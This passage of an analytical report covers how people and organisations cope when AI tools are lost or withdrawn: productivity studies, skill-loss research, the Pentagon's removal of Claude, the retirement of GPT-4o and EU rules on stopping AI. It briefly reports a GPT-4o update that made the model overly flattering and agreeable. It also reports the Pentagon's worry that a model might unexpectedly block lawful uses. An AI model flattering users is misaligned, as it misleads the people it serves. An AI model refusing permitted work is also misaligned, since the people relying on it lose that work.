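While the ban was still in force, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by around 50 percent for two working days. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no overall effect on output, and gains among less experienced programmers. Bonabi and colleagues then found an overall loss of 6.4 percent, with the largest losses among novices.

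| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a person released a version of a program that day | Whether a person did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week |
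| Overall | Down about 50%, only among people who listed an organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced | No significant change | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |
| More experienced | Down | No significant change | No significant change |

The 50 percent figure is the drop in the share of programmers who released a version of a program on an average day. Among programmers who listed an organisation, that share was 2.4 percent, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not fall. Of the 16 such estimates in the paper's main results, only this one is statistically significant. Even if the ban had no effect, 16 independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result 56 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The tests overlap, so this is a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 50 percent figure.

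The two later papers are harder to reconcile. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture how software development works. But they also estimate that output was 7.9 percent lower in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the longer period cannot be the whole explanation.

The papers also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account since 2017 as less experienced, which was about half of their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter as novices. Bonabi and colleagues measured how much people did. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether people worked on a given day, but got similar results when they used counts. The papers also differ in their comparison countries and statistical methods. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian programmers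 with similar ones abroad, while Kreitmeir and Raschky allowed for separate trends in Italy and elsewhere. Nobody has shown which of these choices reverses the result for novices.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices may have lost time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so even if the ban did help novices in 2023, a ban today might not.

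Italians also had ways around the ban. Searches for VPN services, which can disguise a user's location, jumped after it began, and GitHub's AI coding tool, Copilot, still worked. To see whether programmers had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the first group and 8.5 percent in the second. Switching would produce a smaller drop in the first group, but the difference is within the margin of error, and they found no evidence of much switching. The results therefore show the effect of losing one chatbot when some users had substitutes. The average effect estimated in the two better studies is between nothing and several percent.

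### Programmers who use coding agents

Programmers now depend on AI for more of their work than they did in 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) uses data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how much AI tools have increased their output. The combined increase in the number of code changes was an estimated 40 percent with autocomplete and 180 percent once autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were included. The estimated increase in releases of finished software was only 30 percent.

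If developers lost these tools and fell back to their earlier level, code changes would drop by 64 percent (1 − 1/2.8) and releases by 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3). Both figures are well above the 6.4 percent estimated for Italy. They are only an illustration, because people who lose a tool don't necessarily return to their earlier level. Developers might do worse than before if they have to maintain code that an agent wrote and they never studied.

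Nobody appears to have published a study of coding agent outages that could test this. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. From August 2025, it paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The experiment ran into trouble because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

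Among the ten developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with a margin of error from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because the tasks missing from the data were those where developers expected AI to help most.

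The refusals are informative because the developers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably have done the work without AI. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some of them. An employer can insist that staff work without AI in an emergency, though they might still postpone the tasks they most dislike doing by hand.

### Four days without language models

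In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a small diary study of how people cope without language models. They asked heavy users in South Korea to give up the models for four consecutive working days and to write an entry whenever they wanted to use one. Ten people completed the study as instructed: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher.

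Participants underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. Some worked overtime, while others accepted a lower standard; one graduate student sent emails to a professor in imperfect English. Several put work off until the study was over. Participants hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they did not want to be a burden, although some who did ask found people more useful than the model. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". He was used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

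The four days had benefits too. Participants said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves, and felt the results were more their own.

Oh and colleagues chose people because they depended heavily on AI, so the findings do not describe typical workers. The participants also knew that the restriction would end on the fourth day, so they could easily postpone work. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Like METR's experiment, the study did not include the work that was hardest to do without AI.

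### Whether people lose their skills

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomised trial, such AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

A 2025 Polish study examined how doctors who had grown used to such a system performed without it. Their detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this result as a signal for further research rather than as proof. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so another change between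 the periods, such as a different mix of patients, could have caused some or all of the drop.

A newer trial in Norway did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

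| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, but the trial cannot rule out skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that never used AI.

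Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier experiments in which students who had used AI for maths practice or coursework later did worse without it. They ran three more, with 1,222 people in total and sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant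 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped almost twice as many as the others, who solved 74 percent.

Part of that gap came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had passed with the assistant's help. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap narrowed to 71 versus 77 percent. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not. The table groups participants in that experiment by how they said they used the assistant.

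| Group | People | Solved after AI was removed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, used it mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The people who asked for answers had done about as well as the others on the first test, so they were not obviously weaker at the start. But they chose how to use the assistant, and whatever led them to ask for answers may also have made them give up sooner. They also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on solving anything. The experiment is good evidence that people who skip the practice do worse immediately afterwards, but it does not show whether a professional with years of experience loses a skill, or how quickly a lost skill would come back.

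### What a fallback requires

In most of these episodes, people could manage with little backup. Investors could delay buying shares until ChatGPT returned, and Italian programmers could use Copilot. But a traveller whose bank card has stopped working abroad cannot wait. A second model helps when one provider fails, as long as the other does not fail at the same time.

Doing the work without AI requires enough staff as well as skill. Suppose 20 bank employees each answer 50 customers a day with AI and 30 without it. If the AI stops, they can answer only 600 of the usual 1,000 customers a day, even if their skills haven't declined. The other 400 are still waiting the next morning, when another 1,000 arrive. To keep up without AI, the bank would need 34 employees, and paying the extra 14 all year would cancel the savings on staff. A cheaper plan is to decide in advance which enquiries can wait,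 much as utilities decide whom to disconnect first.

An organisation can also check whether its staff still have the skill. It can't tell this from results achieved with AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, for example, found more growths while the system was on but had no lasting gain once it was off. A bank could have employees answer a random sample of enquiries without AI every month, and compare their accuracy and speed with earlier months. The sample has to be random because METR found that people who can choose will hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI. This would also give employees some of the practice they lose by using AI, although nobody has yet established how much they need.

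## Two attempts to remove a model in wide use: Claude at the Pentagon and GPT-4o

The US Department of Defense took seven months in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude, about a month longer than it had planned. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it the same month after users protested, and retired it the following February. The Pentagon was a deployer replacing a supplier's model, while OpenAI was a provider withdrawing its own. In both cases other capable models were available, so few people had to go back to working without AI.

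### How the military used Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In early March 2026 it was still the only one whose models ran on those networks. Some staff used a government version called Claude Gov, and others used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the defence technology company Palantir.

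Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software. She compared it to a chatbot and said it had no connection to weapons. Claude's main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarise them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing work that had once taken days. Analysts could hardly have kept up that pace by hand, so the practical replacement for Claude was another model.

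### The contract dispute

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each strike. The company considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

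The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that concerned Anthropic, and that a supplier should not restrict lawful ones. A senior official said the limits of the two exclusions were unclear, and did not want to negotiate each use separately or have Claude unexpectedly block one (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the exclusions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

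The dispute was therefore about contract terms, not a technical fault. The case is still relevant to correction because staff would have had to do much of the same work to replace a faulty model.

### The order to remove Claude

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. He allowed six months for Anthropic to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 5 March.

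Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set out the details in a memo dated 6 March. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. They had to prioritise systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they had stopped using the products on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists". Units requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

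This rule gave units a reason to declare that they depended on Claude, whereas owners of Australian medical alarms had no such reason to declare their dependence on 3G when it closed. But the rule worked only for units that knew they used Claude. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that Anthropic was gone from their whole supply chain. Their software might, for example, contain open-source code that Anthropic had written. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

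Some contractors dropped Claude quickly. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were already replacing it. Capital Brief reported this in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, published within about a week of Hegseth's announcement.

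### Estimates from minutes to 18 months

In March, people who knew the Pentagon's systems gave very different estimates of how long the change would take. They were estimating different tasks.

| Source of the estimate | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, citing a person close to Palantir | Swapping one model for another on a classified network | Minutes |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Starting to move operations in Iran off Anthropic's products | More than a month |
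| An IT contractor | Recertifying systems that run on Anthropic's products | Months |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one | 12 to 18 months |

Stanley's estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and the last two come from a Reuters article in Air Force Times.

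Installing a new model was quick, but people had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows. One person familiar with the system told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Each replacement also needed a security review before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months.

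The Pentagon finished the migration well before Saunders's 12 months were up. Many systems may have needed only a new model, not full recertification, or the department may have sped up its reviews. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the migration as "fast-tracked", which could mean that reviewers worked faster or checked less.

Staff also had reasons to delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Other staff complied at once and went back to searching some datasets by hand in Excel.

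Kahn was more concerned about the period after the switch. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. She feared they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Such errors would be silent failures, and meeting the removal deadline would not reveal them.

### Missed deadlines and court rulings

In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports that by July the Pentagon had moved its target for removing Claude to the end of September. But TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September.

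Those who had counted on a reversal were nearly right. On 27 August, six days before the original deadline, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic and ordered the government to remove it. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes news reports of the ruling. But the Pentagon had designated the company under two laws, and the ruling covered only one. A week later, a senior official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

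On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted as a serious concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A provider's power to restrict or stop its model also lets it act on a dangerous fault. If a deployer removes one provider for having this power, the next provider of a hosted model will have it too, unless the contract or the way the model runs prevents it.

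### Conflicting accounts of when Claude left Maven

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the rest would follow by the end of the month and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, for the Korean outlet iNews24. The BBC's report came 33 days after the deadline in Davies's memo. Several people told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, as 吳 reports. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and are painful to remove once integrated.

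The two accounts contradict each other if the Iran work ran through Maven, but not if it ran on other classified systems among the last 10 percent. Michael had reason to present the removal as quick, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the public record does not settle the question. Michael's figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether it was a share of systems, users or work. If he meant systems, the first 90 percent could be small tools that were easier to move than the remaining 10 percent.

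The evidence on how well the replacements work is no firmer. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed between the two statements, and neither man offered test results.

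The Pentagon now uses several providers, and Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute. The Pentagon has not reduced its use of AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. This fits Hughes's idea of momentum.

### The rollback, restoration and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs what happened to it.

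In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within days. OpenAI was well placed to do this because it hosted the model, still had the earlier version and knew which update had introduced the fault. Users got back the model they had been using shortly before, so few had reason to object.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and OpenAI restored the old model that month. It later said some people had needed more time to move their existing uses and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Restoring the model was technically easy because OpenAI still had the weights and ran the service. The Australian operators could not have restored 3G so easily after giving its frequencies to newer networks.

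After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI kept it in the menu but used a router to replace it in certain conversations. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. Some users complained about the switching, as users had when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o entirely.

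OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the retirement on 29 January. Some custom assistants built on the model kept it for longer. On 17 February OpenAI also removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the name developers used to call ChatGPT's version of the model. In March 2025 it had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, which developers could have selected as a fixed version, but Wu found that it never did. The newest dated model was from November 2024, so developers could still use a version of GPT-4o, but not the one that ChatGPT's users wanted back.

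### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

Wu collected 61,846 public posts that used the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, on X between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu defined categories and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or for opposing the changes to it. A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 percent.

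| Reason | Posts | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 8,403 | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 7,002 | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 5,763 | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 2,597 | 11% |
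| Other | 365 | 2% |

These figures describe only people who joined a protest, so they cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users missed GPT-4o, or whether those who missed it but did not post had the same reasons. The average account posted almost ten times, so frequent posters may also have strongly influenced the proportions.

The same problem affects Wu's conclusion that users doubted anything could replace GPT-4o. Wu draws it from the finding that only 2.3 percent of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch, but someone who had found a satisfactory substitute had little reason to post under #keep4o.

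The study is more useful for showing what a replacement would have had to provide. The most common reason in the table concerns trust and a relationship, which a developer does not test by comparing two models on a set of questions. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose relationships with it generally formed gradually. If attachment to a general chatbot grows in the same way, a provider that waits longer to withdraw a model will face more of it, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

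Attachment also made it harder to say what counted as a fault. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A successor that felt exactly like the old model would have satisfied many protesters but might have preserved the reliance OpenAI wanted to reduce. Wu counted the reasons people gave and did not measure harm, so those counts don't show that the protesters' attachment was unhealthy.

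The number of posts peaked around the retirement in February 2026, above the level of August 2025, so the volume of protest cannot explain why OpenAI reversed the first removal but not the second. A likelier explanation is that in August people lost ChatGPT's default model in a single day, whereas by February GPT-4o had been optional for six months, and anyone content with a newer model had had time to switch. Wu's data cannot be used to test this, since they do not show how many people were still using GPT-4o.

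### What slowed or reversed each removal

The Pentagon spent much of its time removing Claude on security approvals and rebuilding software. ChatGPT's users needed neither and could start using GPT-5 in the same chat box, yet OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o. How easily people can switch is a poor guide to whether a removal will last, as it was to whether developers would update their code before a model's shutdown.

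Whether users could refuse mattered more. Pentagon staff disliked losing Claude, but their employer could order them to give it up. One official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Contractors who refused stood to lose defence work. ChatGPT's users could complain in public and cancel their subscriptions, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to listen. However, the Pentagon's authority did not speed up the work of removing Claude, and the department had to extend its own deadline.

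Habits slowed both removals, but the reporting on the Pentagon does not describe the kind of attachment expressed in the #keep4o posts. Staff there described Claude as a better tool. A better rival can overcome that preference, and one did if Michael is right about Maven's users. It is less clear what a rival could offer someone who values a particular model because of their shared history with it.

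The Pentagon could remove Claude because rival models could replace it. In early March no other company's models ran on the department's classified networks, and it could meet its target only after approving some. If Claude had been the only capable model, far more units could have claimed to have no viable alternative. A fault shared by all the leading models would create the same difficulty. Neither case involved such a fault, since the Pentagon objected to one company's terms and OpenAI was moving users to its own newer product.

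Two cases cannot show how long removals usually take or how often they succeed. Reporters covered both because they were contentious, and a deployer that quietly replaces a model over a weekend leaves no comparable record. At the Pentagon, approvals, rebuilding, reluctant staff and lawsuits overlapped, so nobody can say how many weeks each added.

The Pentagon's seven months are also a poor estimate of how fast it could act in an emergency. Davies called Anthropic's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk" in his memo, but the Pentagon kept Claude running until its replacements were ready, and the military used it in a war for months after the memo. Commanders who believed the model was giving them wrong targets might have switched it off the same day and accepted slower work.

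## What the law now says about stopping, withdrawing and replacing AI

The Pentagon could order the removal of Claude because it was Anthropic's customer. Public authorities have much less power over a model that other organisations use. The European Union has the most detailed law on the subject, but its main duties to stop or correct faulty AI start only in December 2027. The EU's rules on how banks must prepare to leave a technology supplier already apply. In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary promises, and the main state laws on advanced AI deal with reporting rather than with stopping AI systems.

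### Stopping a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, including hiring, credit assessment and the safety of electricity and water supplies.

The Act also uses "provider" broadly, to cover anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds a chat service on another company's model can therefore be the system provider, while the other company is the model provider.

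Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with stopping a high-risk system. *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can override its output or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and deployers. Withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall also covers systems that deployers already have. *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when they follow the instructions. They must also inform the provider and the authorities.

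None of these articles requires the deployer to keep another way of doing the work. A utility could safely stop its control-room AI and still have nobody trained to take over.

In July 2026 the EU postponed all three duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce them.

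| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to halt, correct and suspend, for the listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National authorities' power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

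Systems already on the market get a further exception. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exception gives companies a reason not to redesign old systems. A company that finds a fault in 2028 can make a minor patch and stay exempt, but if it redesigns the system, it must meet the high-risk rules.

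The amendments also clarified what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a model meant only to make a utility more efficient does not have one. Such a model may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A model that began as a convenience could arguably become high-risk as operators come to rely on it, but someone would have to notice the change.

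### What EU authorities can order

A national authority that has good reason to think an AI system is dangerous must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, Article 79 requires the authority to order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority itself must restrict the system or take it off the national market.

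This power has applied since August 2026, but it depends mainly on a breach, and the high-risk requirements that a faulty system would be most likely to breach are not yet in force. According to the Act's preamble, in Springlex's online edition, the procedure should apply to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. Until December 2027, authorities can therefore use it mainly against the last two groups. Article 82 adds a power over high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, but the EU has also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Many countries were not ready to use the powers already in force. The news site Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

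Fifteen working days is also short compared with the time deployers take to react. In Kim's study of public code, most documented migrations came after the shutdown even when developers had 60 days' notice. An order to withdraw a system within three weeks would probably break many services, unless the company could correct the system without taking it offline.

The European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of some systems, including those whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they run on. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a withdrawal or recall and impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income for each day of delay.

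National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including those a bank builds on an outside company's model. If they suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office oversees, they can ask the Office to act, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement of the AI Act as hybrid, with national authorities covering most AI systems and the rest handled centrally. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and under *Article 93* it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

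Article 93 does not set a notice period for deployers or require the Commission to find out who they are. A provider could comply quickly by switching off a hosted model, but it could not recall downloaded copies of open weights.

### Montana's abandoned shutdown rule

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 deals directly with AI that controls critical infrastructure. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in the Montana Legislature as *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), with a title that included "requiring shutdown capabilities". A deployer would have needed the ability to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

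Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The enacted section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the deployer write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and that the policy take account of a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns".

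The abandoned clause went further than the EU's stop button in one respect, because it would have required a fallback as well as a switch. A utility could not have returned control to people unless it had people able to take over.

### Replacing a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers technology services in general, defined broadly enough to include a hosted AI model. A firm must have an exit plan for any such service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house without disrupting customers. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm's contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service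 during a transition period.

These rules require firms to do something close to what Verint did when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku, but before a retirement date forces them to. But each firm decides for itself which of its functions are critical or important. An exit plan that names a second model also helps little against a fault that both models share, and DORA does not require firms to measure how often their models make the same mistakes.

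Under DORA, European financial supervisors also directly oversee a list of critical technology suppliers. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. All three sell access to AI models, so a bank that uses a model through one of them deals with a supervised company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on the list, which has no separate category for AI models.

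Supervisors can inspect a listed supplier and make recommendations, but they cannot order it to switch off a service. As a last resort they can make banks suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. Banks would then stop using a faulty model, but it would keep running everywhere else.

The United Kingdom has a similar scheme for "critical third parties" to the financial sector. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the financial regulators then set rules for them. A designated supplier must report serious incidents, map the resources its services depend on and prepare for the end of a service. The regulators can direct it to act and can bar it from serving financial firms. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any company by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies that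 finance depends on.

Customers in any sector may have rights under the EU Data Act, whose rules on changing cloud supplier have applied since 12 September 2025. A supplier cannot require more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, suppliers cannot charge for the switch.

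The Data Act helps less when a customer wants to change AI models. It covers shared computing resources that customers can scale up or down on demand, which clearly includes a cloud host but may not include a company that sells only a model's answers. The customer can take its own data, but not the supplier's trade secrets. The bank could therefore take its conversation records, but would have a weak claim to the weights of a model it had fine-tuned, because most of what they contain came from the supplier. The Act also does not ensure that a replacement model will behave like the old one.

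### Reporting failures

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

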